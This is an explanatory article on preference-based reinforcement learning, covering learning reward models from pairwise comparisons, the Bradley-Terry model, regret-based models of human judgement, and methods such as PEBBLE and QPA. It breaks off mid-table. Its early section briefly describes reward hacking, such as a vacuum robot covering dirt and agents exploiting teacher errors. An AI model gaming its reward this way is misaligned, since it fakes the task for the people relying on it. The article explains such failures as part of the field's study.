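# Preference-based reinforcement learning: learning policies from pairwise comparisons, and adapting when preferences shift

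## What is preference-based reinforcement learning?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from relative judgements, such as "this behaviour is better than that one", instead of from numerical rewards. The judgements come from a teacher, which can be a person, an expert in the task, or a program that stands in for one. Researchers have used the approach mostly for robots, simulated robots and games. A close relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is better known because developers use it to train chatbots. The field took shape around 2011 because ordinary reinforcement learning requires somebody to write down the reward, which is difficult in practice.

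### A robot crosses a room

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. For example, a household robot might have to cross a room to its charging dock. The floor has five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4, with the robot starting on square 0 and the dock on square 4. The state is the square where the robot stands. In each state, the robot chooses between two actions. A gentle move takes it one square forward. A fast move jolts it and takes it two squares forward, or one if only one is left. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. Following a policy from start to dock produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A segment is a short part of a trajectory.

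In the ordinary version of the problem, the environment also gives the agent a numerical reward after each action. Suppose that every move has a reward of −1 for the time it takes, and that a fast move's reward is lower by a further c for the jolt. The return of a crossing is the sum of its rewards, and the agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

| Crossing | Return if c = 0.5 | Return if c = 2 |
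|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | −3 | −6 |
| gentle, gentle, fast | −3.5 | −5 |
| gentle, gentle, gentle, gentle | −4 | −4 |

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function r(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the room, the outcome of every move is certain, but on a slippery floor a fast move might carry the robot two squares only nine times in ten. Many formulations also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1.

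Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) keeps the standard reinforcement learning setup except for the reward. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) defines a Markov decision process with preferences by its states, actions, distribution of starting states, transition model, discount factor and a function ρ. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the teacher prefers τ₁, which allows for the teacher making mistakes. The agent never observes ρ, only the teacher's answers to queries that each present a pair of trajectories, and it has to find a policy that agrees with those answers as well as possible. Some methods adjust the policy directly. More often, the agent first fits a reward model, a function whose scores reproduce the answers. This commonly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the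 probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference in their returns.

### Why a comparison is easier to give than a reward

The fast crossing is best in the example if c is below 1, and the gentle one is best if c is above 1. Nothing in the room determines the right value of c, so the robot's owner would have to invent one. Trade-offs of this kind are one of four difficulties that Wirth and colleagues list. Another is how to score events that must be avoided above all else. These seem to call for a reward of minus infinity, which breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number instead. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study of medical treatment that assigned −60 to the death of the patient.

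The remaining two difficulties arise when an agent learns from its reward. A robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it, which is called reward hacking. A reward that arrives only at the goal gives an untrained agent very little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way (reward shaping). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that this often makes matters worse, because the agent can collect the intermediate rewards without doing the task.

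One alternative to specifying a reward by hand is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and the algorithm infers a reward that would explain the demonstration. But this requires someone who can perform the task well, and the learner then struggles to do better than its demonstrator. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. With comparisons, the teacher only needs to recognise the better of two attempts, which is possible even when a robot's body is so unlike a human's that nobody could steer it by hand.

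It is less well established than the argument implies how much easier people find comparing than scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots, but this was an observation from running the study rather than a tested result. The study did test which kind of data a reward model learns from more readily. When a program supplied error-free answers, comparisons worked much better than total scores on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards there varied so widely in size. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

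However, comparisons carry less information than scores, since scores can be converted into comparisons but not the other way round. Wirth and colleagues doubt how much this matters in practice, because it is unclear whether people can convey the extra information reliably. Reward hacking also remains possible, because an agent can learn to exploit errors in its teacher's judgement just as it exploits gaps in a hand-written reward function.

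### Comparing trajectories, actions and states

In a **trajectory comparison**, the owner watches the robot cross twice, once fast and once gently, and picks the better crossing. This is the most widely used of the three kinds and probably the least demanding for the teacher, who judges outcomes and needs no theory of how the robot should move. But if the owner prefers "gentle, gentle, fast" to "fast, fast", the learner must work out which moves led to that preference, a difficulty known as temporal credit assignment.

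Learning from a comparison is harder when the two trajectories start in different states, because the teacher may be responding to a better starting state rather than better behaviour. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. In experiments that Christiano and colleagues published the same year, the clips being compared generally began in different states, and the agents still learned most of the tasks.

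An **action comparison** is a choice between two actions in the same state, such as "on square 0, should the robot move fast or gently?" With c at 0.5, a gentle first move earns a reward of −1 and a fast one −1.5, so a teacher who considers only the next move answers "gently". But the best crossing that begins gently has a return of −3.5, against −3 for the best one that begins fast, so a teacher who thinks ahead answers "fast". Only the second answer is of much use, because short-term answers given in different states do not add up to a plan. The teacher therefore has to foresee what follows each action. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues made the question precise by specifying how the agent acts afterwards: is it better to take action a or action b now, if the agent then follows policy π? If the teacher's long-term answers are reliable, choosing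 the preferred action in every state is already the best policy, so the learner has little left to do except generalise to new states.

In a **state comparison**, the teacher says which of two states they prefer, such as the robot being on square 2 or on square 1. Preferring the first state means that some action available there is better than every action available in the second. The teacher no longer has to compare individual actions but still has to judge what could follow from each state. To turn these preferences into a policy, the learner needs to know which actions lead to which states. It can then choose actions that lead to the most preferred state within reach.

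In the room example, that rule works only for some owners. An owner who hates jolts (c = 2) would still prefer to see the robot on square 2 than on square 1, because square 2 is nearer the dock. A learner that acted on this answer would wrongly choose the fast move. The jolt happens during the move, and the square number doesn't record it. Comparisons of states could express this owner's dislike of jolts only if the state also recorded them.

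Annotated chess games contain many examples of the last two kinds. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe how annotators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and separately mark positions on a scale from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black. The two marks can differ because an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat and still leave a poor position.

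Both of these kinds reduce mathematically to comparisons of trajectories. Two actions in one state are two single-step trajectories, and a comparison of states becomes a set of such pairs, so most of the theory deals only with trajectories.

### From ranking robots to deep networks

Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups with introducing the setting independently in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train robots, and eventually swarms of them, without an accurate simulator. Their robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot then fits an estimate of policy quality to the rankings and uses it to choose the next demonstration. In a maze task, the robot reached the target area after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the rankings alone. The experiments were simulated,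 and a fixed rule generated the preferences by favoring policies that got closer to the target or reached it sooner. The figures therefore measure the reduction in queries, not how well the method works with a real person.

Cheng and colleagues started from an existing algorithm that simulates every action in a state and keeps a training example only if one action clearly beats all the others, so it discards the results when several actions are equally good. Their version learns from every pair of actions with a clear winner, even when both are mediocre. The comparisons came from simulated returns, and hence from a known reward, rather than from a teacher. The following year Fürnkranz and colleagues extended this work into a formal framework. It allows for pairs of trajectories that nobody can rank, as when one treatment shrinks a tumour further and another is less toxic.

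*APRIL* (2012) had the expert compare each new demonstration only with the best one so far. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), objected that judging whole policies asks too much of an expert. They instead showed the expert pairs of short trajectories that began in the same state and were ten steps long in most of their tasks, though their expert was also a program.

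When Wirth and colleagues brought this work into one framework in 2017, the methods were still largely limited to small problems or hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues removed much of this restriction by using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Non-expert contractors compared clips of one to two seconds, and the agents learned simulated robot tasks and Atari games with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. The short clips helped Christiano's group gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments by Akrour's group, for less than ten times as much human time.

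### The relation to reinforcement learning from human feedback

The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later and at first meant the same thing, but usage has since become inconsistent. The paper by Christiano and colleagues is a standard citation for RLHF, although Kaufmann and colleagues observe that it uses the older vocabulary. Some writers reserve PbRL for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences and use RLHF for those that fit a reward model with a deep network. The survey by Wirth and colleagues includes both kinds of method under PbRL.

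Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category. They say that PbRL covers relative judgements (comparisons and rankings), while RLHF also includes numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. They present this as their interpretation of current usage, not as an agreed definition. The distinction is awkward for the many experiments that use a simulated teacher, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward function, because the learning is preference-based but no human gives feedback.

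### The preference landscape

We can picture every possible crossing of the room as a point on a map, with a height that shows how much the teacher values it. We call this a "preference landscape", which is not a standard term. For an owner with c at 0.5, the fast crossing is the highest point. A reward model estimates the landscape from a limited number of answers about which of two points is higher.

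Most methods assume that the expert's preferences stay fixed during training. The function ρ in the formal definition has no time index, so an answer from the first day of training counts as evidence about the same preferences as an answer from the last. Wirth and colleagues noticed this problem, and they use the term "utility function" instead of "reward" partly because the estimate of what the expert wants may drift over time.

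Suppose the owner now starts using the robot to carry glasses. The squares, moves and dock stay the same, but c rises from 0.5 to 2. The return of the fast crossing falls from −3 to −6, while the gentle crossing stays at −4, so every stored answer that favoured speed no longer matches the owner's preference. This is a preference shift. A shift can also happen because an owner's taste drifts gradually, a different person takes over the robot, or a new criterion such as noise begins to matter. What happens to a learner that fitted its reward model to the old preferences, and how many new comparisons does it need before it behaves well under the new ones?

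## What does a comparison reveal about the underlying reward?

When the robot's owner picks one crossing over another, the learner gets a single answer about a reward function with many unknown values. To infer the reward from that answer, the learner has to assume how people's choices depend on the reward. Almost every method uses an assumption from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

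### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Call the two segments σ₁ and σ₂, and let r̂(s, a) be the score that the reward model currently gives to action a in state s. The hat marks an estimate. Adding up the scores along each segment gives the estimated returns G₁ and G₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)).

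The second form is the logistic function, and it depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a larger difference brings the probability closer to 0 or 1. Because the model scores every segment on one scale, it cannot represent a teacher who prefers segment A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Training adjusts r̂ to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is

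loss = −[y log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + (1 − y) log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)].

Here log is the natural logarithm, and y is 1 if the teacher prefers σ₁, 0 if the teacher prefers σ₂, and 0.5 if the teacher considers them equally good.

Suppose two segments have estimated returns of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the teacher prefers the first segment. If the teacher does, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If the teacher prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.12, or 2.13, and training pulls the two returns closer together. If a teacher saw this pair a hundred times and chose the first segment 88 times, the estimates would stay about the same. Training can therefore estimate the size of a difference in reward only from how consistently the teacher answers, not from any single answer.

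### What the answers leave open

Suppose the reward model for the room is correct except that it scores every step 2 too high. With c at 0.5, a gentle move then scores +1 instead of −1, and a fast move scores +0.5 instead of −1.5. In any pair of two-move clips, both returns rise by 4, so their difference and the predicted answer don't change. But complete crossings differ in their number of moves, so the error adds more to the longer ones and reverses the order.

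| Crossing | True return | Return with 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | −3 | 1 |
| gentle, gentle, fast | −3.5 | 2.5 |
| gentle, gentle, gentle, gentle | −4 | 4 |

A robot trained on this reward model would dawdle, even though the model fits every comparison of equal-length clips perfectly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme case in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If each step towards a goal earns a reward of −1 and the learner shifts that to +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal. In their experiments, the standard method did very badly on tasks of this kind until they added a correction.

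The usual workaround is to give every episode the same length, so that a constant added to each step's reward changes every return by the same amount. The *Preference Comparisons* module in imitation, an open-source library for reward learning, stops with an error by default if episodes differ in length. Its documentation warns that the way an episode ends can leak information about the reward and distort an evaluation. For instance, if falling ends the episode, an agent with a positive score on every step will learn not to fall, whatever the teacher answered. Comparing complete crossings of different lengths would also reveal the constant.

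Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. Many versions of the model multiply the difference in returns by a number β, which represents how reliably the teacher follows the reward. Returns of 3 and 1 with β at 1 give a probability of 0.88 that the teacher prefers the higher return, and so do returns of 30 and 10 with β at 0.1. The answers determine only the product of β and the difference, so a learner cannot distinguish a careful teacher with a mild preference from a careless teacher with a strong one. This does no harm with a single teacher, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity matters more when a learner pools answers from several people, because the learner cannot tell whose preferences are stronger.

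A teacher who never makes mistakes can reveal less about the reward than one who sometimes does. Knox's group describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is better if the prize is 11, and the safe action is better if it is 9. In both cases, an error-free teacher who judges each outcome by its reward ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so even unlimited answers cannot show which action is better. If the teacher errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the frequency of the errors would eventually reveal the size of the prize. But with β at 1, that teacher would choose the safe result over the win about 2 times in 100,000 for a prize of 11 and 12 times in 100,000 for a prize of 9, a difference no real study could detect.

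In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) offer a way to decide when such ambiguity matters. They call a reward partially identifiable if several reward functions fit even infinite data equally well. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all of these functions lead to the same result. If the goal is only to find the best policy, an unknown scale is therefore harmless, but an unknown constant is harmless only if episodes have a fixed length.

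Potential shaping, another change that never affects the best policy, gives each state s a number Φ(s), with zero for states that end the episode, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each undiscounted reward. In the room, this could be a bonus of 1 for every square of progress. Every complete crossing covers four squares and gains 4, so comparisons of complete crossings stay the same, but comparisons of clips can change. Without the bonus, "gentle, gentle" has a return of −2 and "fast, fast" has −3, but with it they have 0 and 1. The two reward functions have the same best policy but predict opposite answers to this query, and which prediction is right depends on whether the owner cares where the clip ends.

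### One label for many steps

Credit assignment is difficult because many different step rewards fit the same label. Suppose the owner prefers "gentle, gentle, fast" to "fast, fast", and let g and f be the rewards for a gentle and a fast move. This answer implies only that 2g + f > 2f, or 2g > f. This holds for an owner who dislikes jolts (g = −1, f = −3), but also for one who enjoys watching the robot move (g = f = 1). Comparing two gentle moves with two fast ones would distinguish these owners, because the first would clearly prefer the gentle moves and the second would have no preference.

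After each answer, the loss pushes up the score of every step in the preferred segment and pushes down the score of every step in the other, all by the same amount, so it does not single out the decisive step. In the example with returns of 3 and 1, the push has a strength of 0.12 if the teacher prefers the segment with the higher return and 0.88 if not. The loss lowers the score of a harmless step in a rejected segment as much as that of the step that spoiled the segment. Credit assignment works only through repetition. Pushes roughly cancel for a step that occurs equally often in preferred and rejected segments, but they add up for a step that matters, because it appears more often in one kind of segment.

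Shorter segments have fewer steps among which to divide credit for the teacher's preference, a point that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also makes. But they also show less of what happens next. If each segment is a single step, the teacher's answers don't depend on the discount factor, so they contain no information about how the teacher weighs the present against the future.

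### What states, actions and trajectories each identify

Three standard quantities help compare the kinds of query. The state value V*(s) is the best expected return from state s. The action value Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. Their difference, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. When c is 0.5, the values of squares 0 to 4 are −3, −2.5, −1.5, −1 and 0.

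| Query | Quantity that the answers can rank | What the teacher has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | State value | Everything that good behaviour could still achieve from each state |
| Two actions in one state | Action value or, equivalently, advantage | Everything that follows each action |
| Two complete trajectories | Return | Nothing, because the whole outcome is visible |
| Two segments | Summed reward, if people ignore what happens outside the clip | Nothing, on the same condition |

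Action comparisons cannot show whether square 1 is better than square 3, because both actions start from the same square and its value cancels out. State comparisons do rank the squares, but a state's value combines the next reward with all later rewards. Short-term answers are of little use for states, as they are for actions. Wirth and colleagues point out that such answers do not show whether one visit to the best state is worth more than many visits to a fairly good one.

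The same feedback can also be interpreted in more than one way. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two earlier methods that learned from people's direct reactions to an agent. TAMER treats a reaction as a sample of the optimal action value, while COACH treats it as a sample of the advantage relative to the agent's current policy. Segment comparisons raise the same issue, since the last row of the table holds only if people judge a clip by the rewards inside it.

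### Do people add up the rewards?

There are good reasons to doubt that people prefer whichever clip has the higher summed reward. Knox and colleagues ask the reader to compare two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, so its summed reward is 0. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which makes its summed reward negative. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably choose the second.

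Their alternative is that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much return its decisions gave up. (In the theory of learning, the same word refers to the return an agent loses during training.) The regret of one step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the advantage with its sign reversed, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. If every action has a certain outcome, the values in the middle cancel and leave

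regret(σ) = V*(first state) − (G + V*(last state)),

where G is the summed reward. The preference probability keeps its logistic form, with lower regret taking the place of higher return:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂))).

For the owner with c at 0.5, the two models disagree about the clips from the room.

| Clip from square 0 | Summed reward | Best return still to come | Regret |
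|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| gentle, gentle | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The summed-reward model gives "fast, fast" a 0.27 probability of being preferred, because it doesn't account for the other clip stopping halfway. The regret model gives it 0.62. The two models agree when both trajectories are complete, start in the same state and have deterministic outcomes, because there are no later rewards to predict.

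Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited regret-based answers about all possible segments, any reward function that fits the answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. Regret is never negative, and a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. Answers based on summed reward have no such guarantee, as the examples of the constant and the gamble show.

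Knox's group used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people answer this way. The workers first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and small penalties for driving. After the researchers removed participants who misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. The regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Even when the difference in summed reward between two clips was held fixed, people tended to choose the clip whose final position improved more on its starting position.

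The gain is modest. Those losses correspond roughly to giving the actual answer a probability of 54% and 57%, so both models leave most of the variation unexplained. With fewer than about 100 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, but with larger sets both always led to it. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers purely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

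The evidence from outside grid worlds is more limited. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, five volunteers compared clips, with each clip's return displayed above it as a tie-breaker. The paper describes comparisons in which most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. A few examples from five people cannot establish how common such cases are.

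The regret model assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires knowing how the environment responds to actions, and proposes an intermediate model that requires less knowledge. People may instead imagine whatever future they expect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model of this kind by Marklund and Van Roy, which adds the anticipated value of the last state to the summed reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that judges of a language model's unfinished reasoning also look ahead, and that expecting a bad continuation can reverse their preference.

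If people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by summed reward, it fits something close to the advantage function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. In the room, the learner would assign a fast move no penalty on square 0 and a penalty of 0.5 on square 3, although the jolt is equally unpleasant on both. Maximising these scores still produces the best crossing as long as nothing changes and no stray constant has been added to them. But the scores already contain a plan for one particular room and owner. If the room gets longer or the owner starts to mind jolts more, the learner has no separate jolt penalty to carry over or adjust.

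### Memory and decisive moments

The standard model also assumes that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that all steps count equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dispute both assumptions. People watch a clip from beginning to end, so earlier events can colour how they see later ones, and a few striking moments may dominate their judgement. The proposed model replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

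G = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ.

The reward r̂ₜ at step t depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. If all weights equal 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the standard model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, computes both quantities. The agent then trains only on the rewards.

Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per task themselves and trained agents on stored data. The largest gain came in four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. Agents averaged 49 points with the new model, 20 with the standard one, 24 with a model that had memory but equal weights, and 59 with the task's true reward. The advantage was much smaller in robot-arm tasks (75% success against 73%), and the standard model did better on some tasks. In a separate demonstration, a one-legged robot learned a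 double backflip from 300 labelled pairs. The standard model failed at this because it could not count rotations, which the state did not record.

It is hard to say how much of this reflects human psychology. The new model also did well when a program answered strictly by summed reward, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from a more capable network. But the two older models did noticeably worse with human answers than with the program's on some of the easier tasks, so the human answers evidently depended on something that a plain sum leaves out. Kim's group give the example of a robot in the maze that faces the right way, which a person notices but the program's answers don't take into account. Regret would also explain this example, since a robot facing the exit has better prospects. No experiment here separates the two explanations, and Kim's group leave combining them to future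 work.

### The question changes the answer

Researchers can also try to make people fit a preference model, rather than look for a model that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their first experiment split 124 people into three groups. One group saw each clip's summed reward, another saw its regret and the third saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their answers moved clearly towards agreement with whichever number they saw. This is only a proof of concept, because displaying the numbers requires knowing the reward that the learner is supposed to discover.

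The more practical experiments were small, with nine or ten people per group. Teaching people to calculate summed reward or regret moved their answers towards that quantity. But a reward model fitted to answers from people taught to follow summed reward performed worse than one fitted to untrained people's answers, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the identifiability problems of summed reward. Training people in one game and testing them in another worked for summed reward but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret tired people out. Even so, untrained people's answers in that experiment fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward.

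Changing only the wording had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change. In a version of the game with random teleports, where a good decision can turn out badly, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", unexpectedly moved answers towards regret.

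All participants in these experiments had learned the same reward, so the differences between groups came from the screen, the training and the question. If the wording of the query changes halfway through data collection, a single owner's answers may also change while their wishes stay the same, and a learner that receives only the answers could wrongly treat this as a preference shift.

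## How does an agent learn while people compare its behaviour?

In most work on robots and games, people compare clips of the agent's own behaviour, and the agent keeps producing new clips as it learns. People's answers determine how the agent behaves next, and therefore which clips they see.

### The loop, step by step

For the robot in the room, one round of the loop goes as follows.

1. The robot crosses the room many times under its current policy, with enough randomness that the crossings differ.
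2. It stores each move as a record of the square, the action, the next square and the reward model's score for the move.
3. A selection rule picks pairs of clips from the stored crossings.
4. The owner says which clip in each pair is better, and these answers join all the earlier ones.
5. Training refits the reward model to the answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model's scores in place of rewards.

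The robot then goes back to crossing the room with its new policy. It moves far more often than the owner answers, so it can make thousands of moves between two rounds of questions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is fixed, but here it changes while the agent learns. Suppose the reward model starts with arbitrary scores of −0.1 for a gentle move and +0.1 for a fast one. A crossing of two fast moves scores 0.2 and one of four gentle moves scores −0.4, so the robot learns to rush. The owner hates jolts and keeps choosing the gentler clips. After the model is refitted to these choices, a gentle move scores −0.2 and a fast one −0.9, so the fast crossing scores −1.8 and the gentle one −0.8. The robot now has to unlearn rushing, even though the owner's preferences haven't shifted.

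The teacher has to keep comparing clips as the agent reaches new situations. Christiano and colleagues found that asking all the questions at the start works badly, although it would keep the reward function fixed. Early clips come from an untrained agent, so the answers cover only the situations that such an agent gets into. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

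### The 2017 template

Most later methods modify the system that Christiano and colleagues built, in which the agent kept acting while people compared its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to their answers. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were collected before training began, and the rate of collection then fell gradually. For Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

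The contractors who answered were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and guidance on what counted as good behaviour. The instructions also told them to judge only events they saw in the clip. This amounts to asking for answers based on summed reward, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered without that instruction. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

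On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano's group suggest that the learned reward makes learning easier because it rewards any behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. On one task, in which a four-legged robot had to move forward, human answers worked better than the simulated teacher's. The instructions asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

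The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers each. Most agents improved substantially, but several never matched agents trained on the true reward, and in Qbert the agent trained on human answers failed to pass the first level. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the game's own score with the same kind of learning algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences between people and the simulated teacher mean little.

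The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

The changing reward restricted the choice of learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which improve the policy using experience from its current version and then discard that experience. The agent therefore doesn't learn from outdated scores, but it needs a great deal of new experience.

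### Reusing old experience

An off-policy algorithm can learn from experience that earlier policies collected. It keeps past moves in a replay buffer and draws on them repeatedly. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, adapted one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, to learning from comparisons. Soft actor-critic trains two networks together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the action value Q(s, a). Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the critic learns by moving its estimate towards the target

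r̂(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would choose there.

The stored scores go out of date as soon as the reward model changes. A fast move from square 0 may still be stored with its old score of +0.1 when the refitted model gives it −0.9. A critic that trains on both old and new records learns a mixture of rewards that matches no version of the model. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the score of every stored move after each update of the reward model. The rest of each record stays valid, because a fast move from square 0 still leads to square 2, so relabelling needs no new answers or crossings. However, it doesn't update the teacher's old answers, which matters if preferences shift.

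PEBBLE's other change concerns the start of training. An untrained robot mostly twitches at random, and a person can hardly say which of two twitches is better. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase in which the agent asks nothing and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

bonus(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖.

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest state in the buffer, so the bonus is large when the agent is far from anywhere it has been. This phase lasted 10,000 steps and gave the teacher more varied clips to compare in the first round.

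Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with an error-free simulated teacher on three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. With 1,400 answers, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone improved performance a lot, and adding the exploratory phase improved it further. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 answers, far more than most people would be willing to give.

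The researchers were the teachers in a few demonstrations. A simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got top scores while using only one leg. With 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both legs.

### Which pairs should the teacher see?

The simplest rule picks pairs at random from stored experience. Since answers are scarce, many researchers have tried to pick more informative pairs. The usual method, ensemble disagreement, trains several reward models from different random starting values and chooses the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the teacher will prefer the first clip. At least two must be badly wrong, so the teacher's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give 0.5, they agree, and the clips may be equally good. PEBBLE also has a rule based on entropy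 that would choose this second pair, because it selects pairs with predictions close to 0.5.

Neither rule reliably beats choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement made results worse on some tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, both rules helped with four-legged walking and generally with the harder robot-arm tasks, but not with the simpler bodies.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A pair can be informative about the reward model as a whole and still be useless to the agent at its current stage. In their example, a robot is struggling to pick up blocks while the teacher answers questions about not harming people. They also demonstrated the problem in a simulation where an agent had to cross a square area to reach a goal, with only eight questions. Random and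 disagreement-based selection both tended to pick clips from places the current policy no longer visited. On-policy methods largely avoid this because their clips are always recent. The mismatch arose when replay buffers made old clips available as questions.

Query-policy alignment (QPA) picks pairs at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10, whereas the standard setup keeps 100. It also draws half of the critic's training data from these recent trajectories, so that the critic is most accurate where the reward model is. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label.

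Hu's group give an error bound to explain why recent clips should matter most. Suppose that, averaged over the states and actions that the current policy visits, the reward model's error is at most δ and the critic's error in evaluating that learned reward is at most α. The error in the estimated action values is then at most

δ / (1 − γ) + α.

With γ at 0.99, the bound multiplies an error in the reward by 100. It leaves out errors in places the policy never visits, so answers about those places don't tighten it. The researchers offer this as intuition rather than a precise guarantee.

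With an error-free simulated teacher, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE on all nine tasks. The table gives average returns, except for the door, where it gives success rates.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
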